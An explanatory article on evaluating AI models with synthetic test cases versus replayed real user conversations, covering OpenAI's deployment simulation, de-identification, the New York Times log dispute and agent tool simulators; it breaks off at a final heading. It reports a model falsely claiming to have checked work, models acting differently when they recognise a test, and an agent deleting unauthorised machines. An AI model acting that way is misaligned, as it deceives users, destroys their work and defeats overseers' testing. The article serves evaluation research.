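# Testing AI models on real user conversations and on synthetic test cases

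## What synthetic and production-like test cases are

Developers of AI language models test each new model before releasing it. They give it a large set of inputs and count the answers that break a rule, for example by helping with a crime or deceiving the user. A synthetic test case is an input that a person or another model wrote for the test. In software, "production" means a system that customers are using, and production traffic is the conversations and tasks they bring to it. A production-like test case comes from this traffic or closely resembles it. It is typically a conversation that a user had with an earlier model, with account links and identifying details removed.

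Developers have long used both kinds of test case. In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published results from both side by side and compared them with how its models behaved after release. OpenAI holds the conversations and ran the studies, so outsiders cannot recompute its figures.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation is a set of test cases and a procedure for running a model on them and scoring its answers. For a chat model, a case is usually a prefix, which is a conversation up to and including the user message that the model must answer. A prefix can be a single question or a long exchange. If the model can also edit files or search the web, the case must supply the files or search tool too.

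A grader usually does the scoring. It is a model with fixed instructions for deciding whether an answer shows a given misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the main OpenAI study on the subject, tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour this way. Some were kinds of forbidden content, such as sexual material, and others were actions, such as lying to the user about having used a tool. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers, graded only the last reply in each conversation.

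Graders make mistakes, and a grading mistake can look like a change in the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives a small example. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a test for hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, a use its policies allow.

### Where the cases come from

In the oldest method, a person thinks of a situation in which the model might misbehave and writes a test case for it by hand. Many of these cases come from red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weak points. OpenAI's test for jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) comes from red-teaming.

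Models can also generate the cases, which is cheaper and allows variation that a fixed script lacks. OpenAI tests models on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance through long conversations with a simulated adversarial user. The conversation changes with the tested model's replies, so one scenario can develop in many ways, and the test can reveal problems that appear only late in an exchange.

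Challenging prompts are real prompts from production traffic that OpenAI kept for testing because an earlier model had answered them badly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 explains that recent models passed the older standard test almost perfectly, so it no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety. The harder set does, but OpenAI notes that its failure rates are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI tests for factual errors in a similar way, using conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes.

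The remaining source is a representative sample of traffic. The tester draws user messages at random, each with the conversation that led up to it. Williams and colleagues sampled uniformly from the ChatGPT conversations they were able to use, which excluded business accounts and conversations with file attachments, among others. Their sample therefore represents a large share of ChatGPT traffic, but not all of it. They then had a candidate model, one that OpenAI was considering for release, write the next reply. This procedure is called deployment simulation.

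A set of real user prompts isn't necessarily representative. If the prompts were chosen because they are challenging, for example, the set doesn't show how common challenging prompts are among user messages.

### Can it fail, and how often will it?

A tester may want to know whether a model can be made to fail at all. One bad answer is enough to show that it can, however unusual the prompt, so it makes sense to try prompts that seem likely to cause failures. If the tester finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

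Estimating how often the model will fail in use is a separate aim. The usual measure is incidence, the share of assistant turns (single replies by the model) in which a given misbehaviour occurs, usually stated per 100,000 turns. Williams and colleagues describe the two aims as intertwined in ordinary practice, where testers often use the same collection of difficult prompts for both. However, failure rates on difficult prompts can differ greatly from those in use. GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on challenging prompts for harassment, meaning it failed on 17.8% of them. From a broadly representative sample, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would break the same policy, a rate about 320 times lower. Both figures are for the model without OpenAI's additional filters, and the company expected the rate users encounter to be even lower.

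The two figures are consistent with each other, and a short formula connects them. Divide all traffic into contexts, that is, kinds of situation. Let *w* be the share of traffic that falls in a context, and *p* the model's failure rate there. Then

incidence = sum over all contexts of (*w* × *p*).

A test score is the same sum with different weights, because the tester decides how many cases each context gets. The two sums are equal when the tester's weights match the traffic, or when the model fails equally often in every context, which would be unusual. Otherwise they can differ, and one can rise while the other falls from one model to the next.

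The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose context A is everyday use, B is borderline requests and C is determined attempts to get forbidden help. A new model replaces the old one, while the traffic stays the same.

| Context | Share of traffic | Old model's failure rate | Old failures per 100,000 turns | New model's failure rate | New failures per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
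| A | 99% | 0.01% | 9.9 | 0.03% | 29.7 |
| B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 4.5 | 0.5% | 4.5 |
| C | 0.1% | 20% | 20.0 | 10% | 10.0 |
| All | 100% | 0.0344% | 34.4 | 0.0442% | 44.2 |

On a test set split evenly between B and C, the old model fails 10.25% of the time, the average of 0.5% and 20%, and the new model fails 5.25% of the time. Failures fall by nearly half on the test, but users encounter about 28% more of them, because the failure rate in A tripled and the test contains no cases from A.

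There was good reason to leave A out. At the old model's rate, a tester would need about 10,000 everyday conversations to expect a single failure, so a few hundred prompts from C are a far better use of time. The test also correctly showed that the new model is better in C. If failures in C are the ones that hurt people, the new model may even be the better one to release. The formula can't determine this because it counts every failure the same, so a developer who cares about severity has to count grave and minor failures separately.

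Something like this reversal has happened with real models. Williams and colleagues published challenging-prompt results and production rates for four successive models, and for violent wrongdoing the two moved in opposite directions at every step. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures on the challenging prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the production rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns. With GPT-5.2, failures on the challenging prompts fell to 2.1% and the production rate rose to 24.9. With GPT-5.4, those failures rose to 2.9% and the production rate fell to 15.9.

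This is the worst category in their data. For hateful content, the two measures moved together at all three steps. A mismatch could also arise because OpenAI measured each model's production rate on that model's own traffic, and the mix of contexts may have changed along with the model. Small differences on a test can also be noise.

Test results can also disagree before release, when the developer still has to decide what to do about it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the failure rate on challenging prompts for sexual content fell slightly, from 5.6% for GPT-5.5 to 5.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version. The deployment simulation in the same document forecast a rise in failures, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. OpenAI judged that the absolute rate remained low and that the model still met its safety bar.

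### The same division in software engineering

Software engineers had this argument decades earlier. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993), who worked at AT&T Bell Labs, proposed that a development team should spend its effort on each function in proportion to its use. To estimate how people will use the system, the team writes an operational profile, which lists everything the system does and the probability of each item. In a telephone service example from Musa's teaching slides (Musa, 1999), an answered voice call to a customer without a pager has probability 0.18, an unanswered one 0.17 and a fax call 0.15, and the probabilities of all the items add up to 1.

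A wrong operational profile leads to a wrong reliability forecast. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system whose reliability in beta testing, with early users, differed from its reliability model's prediction. The paper attributes the difference to the early users having a different operational profile.

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares testing by operational profile with what it calls debug testing, in which the tester looks for inputs likely to break the program. Its formula for the probability of failure is the weighted sum above, with a single input in place of each context. A conventional program either fails on an input or does not, so *p* is 1 or 0. For a language model, *p* has to be a rate, because the model can answer the same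 prompt well on one attempt and badly on the next. When a test set is chosen in any way other than by the profile, according to the paper, the chance of a failure in testing "bears no necessary relation to the failure probability in operational use".

Frankl and colleagues mainly wanted to know which method leaves the better program after developers fix every defect the tests reveal. They found that it depends. If a program has a single defect that ordinary use triggers with probability *q* per run, and each debug test triggers it with probability *d*, the expected failure probability after *T* tests is *q*(1 − *d*)^*T* for debug testing and *q*(1 − *q*)^*T* for operational testing. Debug testing is therefore better when *d* is larger than *q*, meaning that the inputs the tester chooses are more likely to trigger the defect than ordinary use is.

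When a program has several defects, the better method can depend on how many tests are run. In one example from Frankl and colleagues, a program has one defect that shows up once in 1,000 runs and nineteen that each show up once in 10,000. The debug tester is good at finding the more frequent defect but very poor at finding the others. After 400 tests, debug testing leaves the program slightly more reliable, with an expected failure probability of 0.00226, compared with 0.00250 for operational testing. The two methods are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests, the probability is 0.0007 with operational testing and 0.0019 with debug testing. Frankl and colleagues also describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and fixing defects that are too rare to matter, and the program hardly improves for its users.

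They still saw a use for debug testing. When the remaining failures are extremely rare in use, a sample of ordinary use will almost never contain one, and only a deliberate search has some chance of finding them. But even a successful search cannot show that the program has become reliable enough to fail that rarely.

Frankl and colleagues thought that a full profile, input by input, was far too detailed to obtain for many applications, and that even a rough one took considerable work. A company that runs a language model chat service and keeps its conversations can skip this work, because a random draw from the records is already a draw from the profile, at least for the recent past. Their analysis also assumes that a fix removes some failures and adds none, but retraining a language model can add failures. The assumption rules out cases like the new model in the table above, which is better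 in C and worse in A.

### Three charges against synthetic cases

In June 2026, OpenAI argued for deployment simulation and raised three objections to traditional evaluations. The objections appear in its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) and, in slightly different words, in the paper by Williams and colleagues.

- **Narrow coverage.** Testers can only write cases for misbehaviour that they have thought of. Each new kind needs a new evaluation, which takes time and labour, and old evaluations saturate.
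- **Skewed selection.** Testers choose cases because they expect them to produce failures, often in situations where failures have occurred before. In terms of the formula, the weights are wrong. Williams and colleagues speak of a "deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs".
- **Recognisability.** A model may infer from the style of a case that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. This is evaluation awareness, and it affects *p* itself, so that a tester who had every weight right would still get the wrong answer.

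The three criticisms do not apply equally to every source of test cases. Skewed selection is as much a problem for challenging prompts, which users wrote, as for invented ones. Recognisability is mainly a problem for synthetic cases, and OpenAI noted that many of its traditional evaluations avoid it because they draw on production traffic. All three criticisms concern tests used to predict behaviour in deployment, but Williams and colleagues call traditional evaluations "crucial" for stress-testing a model in situations that users will hardly ever create.

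## Collecting conversations and removing what identifies people

For their deployment simulations, Williams and colleagues gave every eligible user turn (a single message from a user) in recent traffic the same chance of selection. They kept the conversation up to and including the chosen message and removed the old model's reply and everything after it. The user wrote the later messages in response to that reply, and the candidate model will write a different one.

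Incidence is measured per turn, so the sample has to give every turn the same weight. In an invented example, a service holds 90 conversations with one user turn each and 10 conversations with 40 each. The long conversations contain 400 of the 490 turns, or 82%. If the model fails on 0.1% of turns in the short conversations and 1% in the long ones, its incidence is 0.83%. A tester who picked conversations at random, and then one turn from each, would measure only 0.19% on average.

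Oversampling conversations that users reported or automatic filters flagged would skew the measured failure rate, as a set of challenging prompts does. Suppose these conversations contain 1% of all turns, and the model fails on 2% of those turns and 0.02% of the rest. The true failure rate is about 40 per 100,000 turns, but a sample with half its turns from these conversations would give 1,010, about 25 times too high.

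A tester who knows the true shares can correct for this by weighting each group accordingly, and Williams and colleagues suggest a version of this for very rare failures. Weighting doesn't help with failures nobody has noticed yet, because flags mark problems someone already knew to look for, and a new model may fail in conversations that the old one handled well. If half the sample is flagged conversations, the tester has only about half as many ordinary ones in which to find such a failure.

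### What the sample leaves out

The main study used ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" models of the GPT-5 series, from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It left out:

- Temporary Chats, a mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history
- conversations by OpenAI employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- the API, through which other companies' software calls the models
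- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with file attachments.

Williams and colleagues give no failure rates for most of the excluded traffic, so one can only reason about what it might contain.

People who withhold their data or open a Temporary Chat may do so because the subject is sensitive, such as an illness, suicidal thoughts or a crime. If so, the sample has too few of the conversations in which a model might give dangerous advice about self-harm or help with wrongdoing. If cautious users mostly ask about ordinary work, the sample could instead have too many of those conversations. Finding out would require analysing the conversations that these users withheld.

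Enterprise customers use ChatGPT for work, where an invented figure or a false claim to have finished a task can end up in a contract. API traffic differs even more from the sample. API developers write their own instructions for the model, and their programs may act on its answers before anyone reads them. A model that behaves well under ChatGPT's standard instructions could behave badly under a developer's. People who want to misuse a model on a large scale also have reason to prefer the API to a chat window.

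Codex can edit files and run commands, so it can fail in ways that an ordinary chat reply can't, for example by deleting someone's work. Attachments are missing from the sample because OpenAI's pipeline could not process them, so the sample can't show how often a model misreads a scanned contract or follows hostile instructions hidden in a document.

Leaving out employees probably makes the sample more like customer traffic, since staff may be trying to break the model on purpose. But it also excludes failures inside the company, where an agent may have access to internal systems. OpenAI covered part of this gap with a separate experiment on about 120,000 Codex task records from its own staff, sampled uniformly from the tasks for which it had the complete state of the code.

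OpenAI applies the same exclusions when it measures a model's behaviour after release, so a successful forecast doesn't show that the exclusions are harmless. Suppose a tenth of a service's turns are excluded, and the model fails on 100 per 100,000 of those turns and 20 per 100,000 of the rest. The rate for the whole service is 28 per 100,000, but a forecast of 20 would look perfect because the measurement after release would also give 20.

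### The 1.3 million conversations

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. They dated each conversation by its last user message.

| Model in service | Dates | Conversations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
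| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

More than half of the conversations come from a 15-day period in March 2026, starting a week after GPT-5.4's release. OpenAI used these conversations to measure how GPT-5.4 behaved in deployment. The prefixes for the GPT-5.4 forecast came from the GPT-5.2 conversations. OpenAI sampled about 2,100 conversations per day for GPT-5 and about 47,000 per day for GPT-5.4.

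The size of a sample limits which failures it can reveal. A failure that occurs once in 200,000 turns will appear once, on average, in a sample of 200,000, but more than a third of such samples won't contain it. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages.

### Removing names, numbers and telling details

The simplest part of de-identification is removing account data. A chat service can store a conversation with a user number, an email address and other account details. The operator deletes these fields from the test copy so people working with it can't look up who wrote a message.

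The text itself may still contain direct identifiers, such as names, phone numbers and street addresses. A simple program can find an email address by its format. Names are harder because "Rose" may be a person or a flower, and software needs the surrounding words to tell which. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download and run, uses the words on both sides of each piece of text to identify personal information to mask. OpenAI released it on 22 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). OpenAI's model card lists stress tests of the filter in several languages and against deliberate evasion, all on synthetic data.

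For the deployment simulations, OpenAI says it automatically removed account-linked identifiers and identifiable information before running its evaluations. Neither its announcement nor the paper names the tool, reports how often it missed something, or describes what replaced the removed words.

Details that identify a person only in combination are the hardest to handle. For example, a user might write: "I'm Marta Lind, the only vet on Storholm. Since the ferry accident in March, my sister's husband, the mayor, has been pressing me to sign papers for animals I never examined. Can I report him?" If a filter replaces the name and the island with placeholders, the message still mentions her job, the ferry accident and her brother-in-law's position as mayor. Together, these would still identify her to anyone who lives on the island, and a stranger could probably find her by looking up the accident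 in a newspaper archive.

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *OpenAI’s New Privacy Filter* (2026) describes this as a weakness of traditional redaction tools, which look for known formats. OpenAI claims that Privacy Filter picks up more of the context, but acknowledges that it can make mistakes, including missing uncommon identifiers.

A stricter filter could also remove the vet, the accident and the mayor. That would leave only the question of whether one unnamed person can report another for something unspecified, which would no longer test a model much. The original was difficult because the man was both a relative and an official with power over the writer.

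Even ordinary placeholders can change what a case tests. If the filter replaces a user's 2012 birth date with "[DATE]", neither the model nor the grader can tell that the user is a child, and the user's age may determine whether an answer breaks the rules. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the filter removes the address, the model can't open the page and may make up a summary, which it would never have done for the real user. A message full of bracketed labels also looks like a form or a test item, so the model may take it for a test.

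An alternative is to replace each detail with an invented one of the same kind, using the same replacement throughout the conversation. Marta becomes Elin, and her birth date moves by a few weeks. The text still reads naturally. However, a web search for the invented person will find nothing, and an invented postcode may not match the town.

Any such effect would add error to OpenAI's forecasts, because the old model answered the user's original words while the candidate model answers the de-identified version. When OpenAI has a released model answer its own past conversations again and compares the rates, the gap includes the effects of de-identification and of every other difference between the simulation and the live service. The published results don't separate these causes.

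### Analysis without human readers

A company can also expose less private information by having models read the conversations and giving its staff only totals. In OpenAI's study, models did the grading, and the company reported only aggregate rates and comparisons.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an early system of this kind, Clio, in 2024. One model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. The system groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then discards groups that come from too few people and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst might learn that many people ask for help with job applications, but would not see the applications themselves.

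Clio summarizes conversations to show how people use a model. Its summaries can't replace prefixes, because a candidate model needs the full text to answer. Deployment simulation therefore has to keep more of each conversation than Clio shows its analysts. If a report gives only totals, outsiders can't read the answers that a grader marked as failures, so they can't judge whether the grader was right.

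### Contractors who read conversations

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, published in September by the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate the chatbot's replies. Cox saw leaked internal documents and some of the prompts, and found that the prompts could include sensitive personal information. One person who worked with them doubted that users had any idea of this.

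Project Lily is meant to improve ChatGPT's answers, and nothing in the report connects it with deployment simulation, but it also relies on automatically removing personal details from real conversations. OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before the contractors see a prompt, and that they don't see usernames, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises the investigation, adds that OpenAI uses Privacy Filter for this work and that the filter is more likely to miss details in short conversations.

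According to the same summary, contractors also receive an overview of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes location. This makes it easier to identify the user by combining details, because contractors see facts from many conversations alongside the one they are reviewing.

Consent is a separate objection, because the setting that makes conversations eligible for this review is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users, who may have "allowed" it without seeing it. 404 Media asked whether OpenAI had explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts. OpenAI did not answer directly, but after publication it pointed to a page on its website where it says that people may review content to "improve model performance".

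Anthropic confirmed that people review conversations with its models too. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, the company said it does this only for users who have turned on a setting to help improve its models, and that it first removes account identifiers such as email addresses.

Whether users are included by default affects the quality of the test as well as its fairness to them. If people have to opt in, the sample contains only those who chose to, and they may differ from other users. An opt-out sample is closer to ordinary traffic, but it includes many people who never made a choice. Williams and colleagues say privacy updates are one of the changes that can make past traffic a poor guide to future traffic, because they alter which conversations are available.

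### ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

The copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI involves de-identified conversations. The publishers want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In July 2025 they asked for 120 million chat logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million with private information removed, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

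The two sides then disputed whether OpenAI had to hand over the entire sample. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to do so in November 2025. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the users, and that anonymisation would not keep their chats private. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that the scale of the disclosure was disproportionate to the needs of the case. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and produce only some of the conversations.

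District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported. He found that Wang had weighed privacy adequately. She had relied on the reduced number of logs, their de-identification and a protective order limiting what the parties may do with the material, so the court did not treat de-identification as sufficient by itself.

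The publishers also complained that OpenAI had removed too much. MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* quotes their letter to the judge, in which they alleged that OpenAI had redacted the web addresses of their own articles. Those addresses are evidence in a case about copied articles. Wang called the amount of redaction "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo the work and redact less, according to MLex's *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*. The publishers put the number of automatic redactions at about 19 billion, according to Darth Sahara's (2026) report for the Russian site iXBT, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*. That would average 950 per conversation.

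On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for this and other conduct. In their brief, they say the redactions made the logs "unusable" (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, and that it skewed the sample by replacing millions of the logs they had requested with others. If the missing conversations differed from their replacements, the sample would no longer represent the original traffic, even if the parties had drawn it carefully.

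An OpenAI spokesperson called the accusations "blatantly false" in a press statement and accused the New York Times of trying to invade the privacy of people with no part in the case (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In August, the company told the court that it had neither violated a preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search for copyrighted material (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). The publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling on 2 November 2026 (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

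## Replaying a conversation with a new model

In a replay, the candidate model writes the answer that follows a prefix. In an invented example, the treasurer of a choir pastes 40 payment records into ChatGPT and asks who still owes this year's subscription. GPT-5.2 names six people. She asks, "Did you check all forty, or just the top of the list?" GPT-5.2 says it checked them all, and she replies that one of the six paid in January.

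Suppose OpenAI randomly selects her question about the forty records. The prefix is then the records, her first request, the six names and the question. OpenAI removes GPT-5.2's reply to the question and her message about January, and gives the prefix to GPT-5.4, the candidate model.

### From prefix to forecast

GPT-5.4 should answer with the same standing instructions, tools and amount of reasoning as in the live service. For example, a replay without the search tool would be a poor way to measure how often the model lies about its searches. The software that generates the text can matter too. In their main study, Williams and colleagues used different software from the live service, and they suspect that this difference caused most of the mismatch between simulation and reality. OpenAI has since corrected it.

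In the example, GPT-5.4 answers that it went through all forty records and that the six names are right. Its chain of thought shows that it looked at ten records and guessed the rest. One of OpenAI's 20 categories is misrepresenting work completion, which means claiming to have finished a task or answered a question without having done so. The grader for this category reads the conversation and GPT-5.4's chain of thought, and marks the answer as a failure. It does not mark the six names as a failure, even if they are wrong, because GPT-5.2 wrote them.

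Williams and colleagues call this kind of replay 5.4→5.2. The arrow points from the model that writes the answer to the model whose traffic supplied the prefix, so 5.4→5.2 means GPT-5.4 answering in GPT-5.2's conversations. The treasurer's conversation contributes one failure to the count. For each category, the forecast is essentially

rate(5.4→5.2) = answers marked as failures ÷ answers graded.

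For misrepresenting work completion, OpenAI's forecast was about 281 per 100,000 turns.

Before calculating its forecasts, OpenAI searches the new answers for kinds of failure that are not yet on its list. It then freezes the list and the graders' instructions. If it releases the model, OpenAI applies the same graders to a sample of the model's real conversations and compares only the forecast rates with the measured rates. The treasurer is probably not in that sample, and nobody checks whether GPT-5.4 would have misled her. After GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI measured about 259 cases of misrepresented work per 100,000 turns.

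Freezing the graders matters because they miss some failures, and a new version may miss a different share. Suppose 50 of every 100,000 answers misrepresent the work. A grader that catches 60% of them flags 30, and an improved grader that catches 90% flags 45, so switching graders would make the rate appear to rise by half. Keeping the same grader avoids this but doesn't make it accurate. If it misses 40% of failures both times, the forecast can match the later measurement exactly while both are too low.

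The simulation has to stay the same too. After publishing the GPT-5.5 forecasts, OpenAI changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check the forecasts against what happened. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says it will prioritize making such checks possible in future.

The same notation covers replays in which a model answers in its own past conversations:

| Rate | Who writes the answer | Whose conversations | What it is for |
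|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4→5.2 | GPT-5.4, in simulation | GPT-5.2's | Forecast for GPT-5.4 |
| 5.2→5.2 | GPT-5.2, in simulation | GPT-5.2's | Baseline for comparing the two models |
| 5.4→5.4 | GPT-5.4, in simulation | GPT-5.4's | Check on the simulation after release |
| GPT-5.4 in production | GPT-5.4, in live use | GPT-5.4's | The outcome |

The baseline is useful when the simulation distorts the failure rates. Suppose GPT-5.5 fails 40 times per 100,000 turns in live use, but only 20 times when it replays its own conversations. If GPT-5.6 Sol fails 30 times in simulation, it looks better when compared with GPT-5.5's live rate. But its rate is 50% higher than GPT-5.5's simulated rate, which suggests about 60 failures in live use. This estimate is valid only if the simulation changes both models' failure rates by the same factor. OpenAI compared the two models this way before releasing GPT-5.6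 Sol, and forecast that the new model would misrepresent its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

### Only one new reply

The replay ends with GPT-5.4's answer to the treasurer, so it can't show what she would do next. She might notice the mistake and ask for a proper check, or she might send a reminder to someone who has already paid. A replay also can't show how users adapt to a model over time. If the model refuses more often, some will rephrase their requests and others will give up. If it is more capable, they may bring it harder work.

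The prefix also contains the old model's replies, so GPT-5.4 has to answer the treasurer's question about a list of names that it did not write. In a real conversation, GPT-5.4 would have written the earlier replies too. It might have got the list right, and the treasurer might never have needed to ask.

This can bias a forecast even if the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose a candidate model encourages unhealthy dependence in 1% of the turns that follow a flattering reply and in 0.1% of all other turns. In the old model's conversations, 1% of the sampled turns follow a flattering reply, so the replay gives a forecast of 0.109%. The candidate flatters more, so 5% of the turns in its own conversations follow a flattering reply. Its real rate will be 0.145%, so the forecast is about a quarter too low.

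Williams and colleagues call the method a single-turn approximation. In preliminary experiments, they found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, though they give no figures. One reason may be that the sample already includes turns from late in long conversations. A prefix with thirty earlier exchanges tests how the candidate behaves after thirty exchanges, as long as the old model's replies resemble those the candidate would have written. Simulating further turns also requires a model to play the user, and its messages may be less realistic than a real user's. In its June post, OpenAI still listed multi-turn simulation as a possible way to improve the method.

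An average over many categories could hide a problem in one of them. Emotional reliance, in which a model encourages harmful dependence on itself, seems likely to build up over several exchanges. OpenAI had measured 12.6 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and forecast 10.6 for GPT-5.4, but it measured 32.1 after GPT-5.4's release. The single-turn method may have contributed to this error, as may other differences between the simulation and live use.

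OpenAI also tests models in long conversations with a simulated adversarial user, where a grader checks every reply. Like the challenging prompts, these conversations are difficult by design, and they did not predict the increase either. The GPT-5.6 system card reports a higher share of acceptable replies for GPT-5.4 (98.5%) than for GPT-5.2 (95.3%).

### Agents and the state of the world

An agent can run commands, edit files and query other services. It may take hundreds of these actions after a single request, choosing each one based on earlier results. The full record of its messages, actions and results is called a trajectory. For an agent, the "one reply" in a replay is everything it does after the user's last message. This part of the trajectory is called a rollout.

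A faithful replay would need the files, web pages and services to be as they were when the user made the request. By the time of the test, colleagues have edited the files, the pages have new text, and a service that was down for ten minutes is working again. OpenAI can rarely restore all of this. It could connect the candidate model to the live systems instead, but then the test might leak data or damage someone's work, which are the kinds of harm the forecast is meant to predict.

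OpenAI found an example of such damage while monitoring GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company. A user had authorised the agent to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers). When it couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. The agent later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone. The same mistake in a test with live access would have caused the same loss.

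To test customer-support agents, *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) used a language model to produce the results of calls to 281 tools from a production catalogue. The paper describes live company tools as unsuitable for large tests because they limit the number of requests, often have no separate test version and could let an agent change real customer data. Fixed replies would not work either, since the right result may depend on the customer's account and on what the agent has already done.

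### How the tool simulator works

OpenAI's solution is also a tool simulator, a model that supplies the result of each tool call so the candidate model never touches a live system. Williams and colleagues gave the simulator four aids, illustrated here with an invented task. An employee asks Codex why the nightly backup keeps failing. GPT-5.4 reads a log, queries a storage service that doesn't respond, tries again and corrects a file path. In the replay, GPT-5.5 gets the same request.

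GPT-5.5 also begins by reading the log. The simulator has the original trajectory, so it can return the text that GPT-5.4 received. If GPT-5.5 asks for only the last hundred lines, the simulator can derive a suitable result from the recorded one. The trajectory also preserves errors such as the storage service's failure to respond. Williams and colleagues consider this important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The original trajectory is less helpful when the candidate takes a very different approach.

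GPT-5.5 then searches the code for every place that mentions the backup folder, which GPT-5.4 never did. The simulator has a copy of the codebase as it was at the time of the request, including files not yet in version control. It runs the search on this copy in a container, an isolated environment where commands can run without affecting anything outside, and returns the actual result. This works for any command that doesn't need the network or another external system.

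Next, GPT-5.5 requests a list of folders from the storage service. The simulator can look up similar calls in a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, which shows what the service's responses normally look like. It also has read-only access to some network services, so it can check what the request would probably have returned. But this only shows the services' current state, so a folder that existed in March may be gone by the time of the test.

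Finally, GPT-5.5 tries to delete an old folder to make space. The simulator reports that the folder is gone but leaves the real one intact, so the grader can count an unauthorised deletion that did no damage. If GPT-5.5 lists the folders again, the simulator has to leave the deleted folder out. If it copies the list from the real service, the folder will reappear.

*MCP-Persona* (2026) instead uses a language model to work out from recorded calls how a tool behaves and to write a program that imitates it. The program saves changes between turns and checks requests against them, so it rejects a request to add an event to a calendar that doesn't exist. A program like this can keep track of a deleted folder more reliably than a model that composes each answer afresh, but the accuracy of its rules depends on what the model inferred from the recorded calls. The method also needs a separate program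 for each tool, while OpenAI's simulator can attempt to answer a call that it has never encountered.

### Telling real rollouts from simulated ones

Williams and colleagues tested the simulator with the roughly 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI staff. GPT-5.4 had carried out the original tasks, and GPT-5.5 was the candidate. GPT-5.4 also served as both the tool simulator and the discriminator. As the discriminator, it received a prefix with two rollouts in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to choose the real one.

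Without the aids, the discriminator wrongly chose the simulated rollout 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid that Williams and colleagues tested appeared to help by itself, and the benefits appeared to add up.

The researchers had tuned the simulator and this discriminator against each other over eight rounds, with agents alternately rewriting the simulator's instructions to fool the discriminator and the discriminator's instructions to catch the simulator. This probably made the discriminator harder to fool. It may also have removed the simulator's flaws that GPT-5.4 detects, while leaving others that a different model or an experienced programmer would spot.

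OpenAI's other tests give some idea of how much the result can vary. For the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI used an earlier simulator that had only the codebase and the original trajectory. A GPT-5.4 judge picked the simulated rollout 47.5% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used all four aids and made GPT-5.6 Sol the judge, which picked the simulated rollout 42% of the time. The newer judge may have been better at spotting flaws, but the candidate also changed, and the tasks came from more recent traffic.

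The main test also paired rollouts from different models, with GPT-5.4 producing the real one and GPT-5.5 the simulated one. The discriminator may have reacted to differences in style or skill unrelated to the tools. If it sometimes spotted an artificial tool result but at other times mistook GPT-5.5's better work for the real rollout, the two effects could cancel out and leave its accuracy near 50%.

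### From looking real to predicting behaviour

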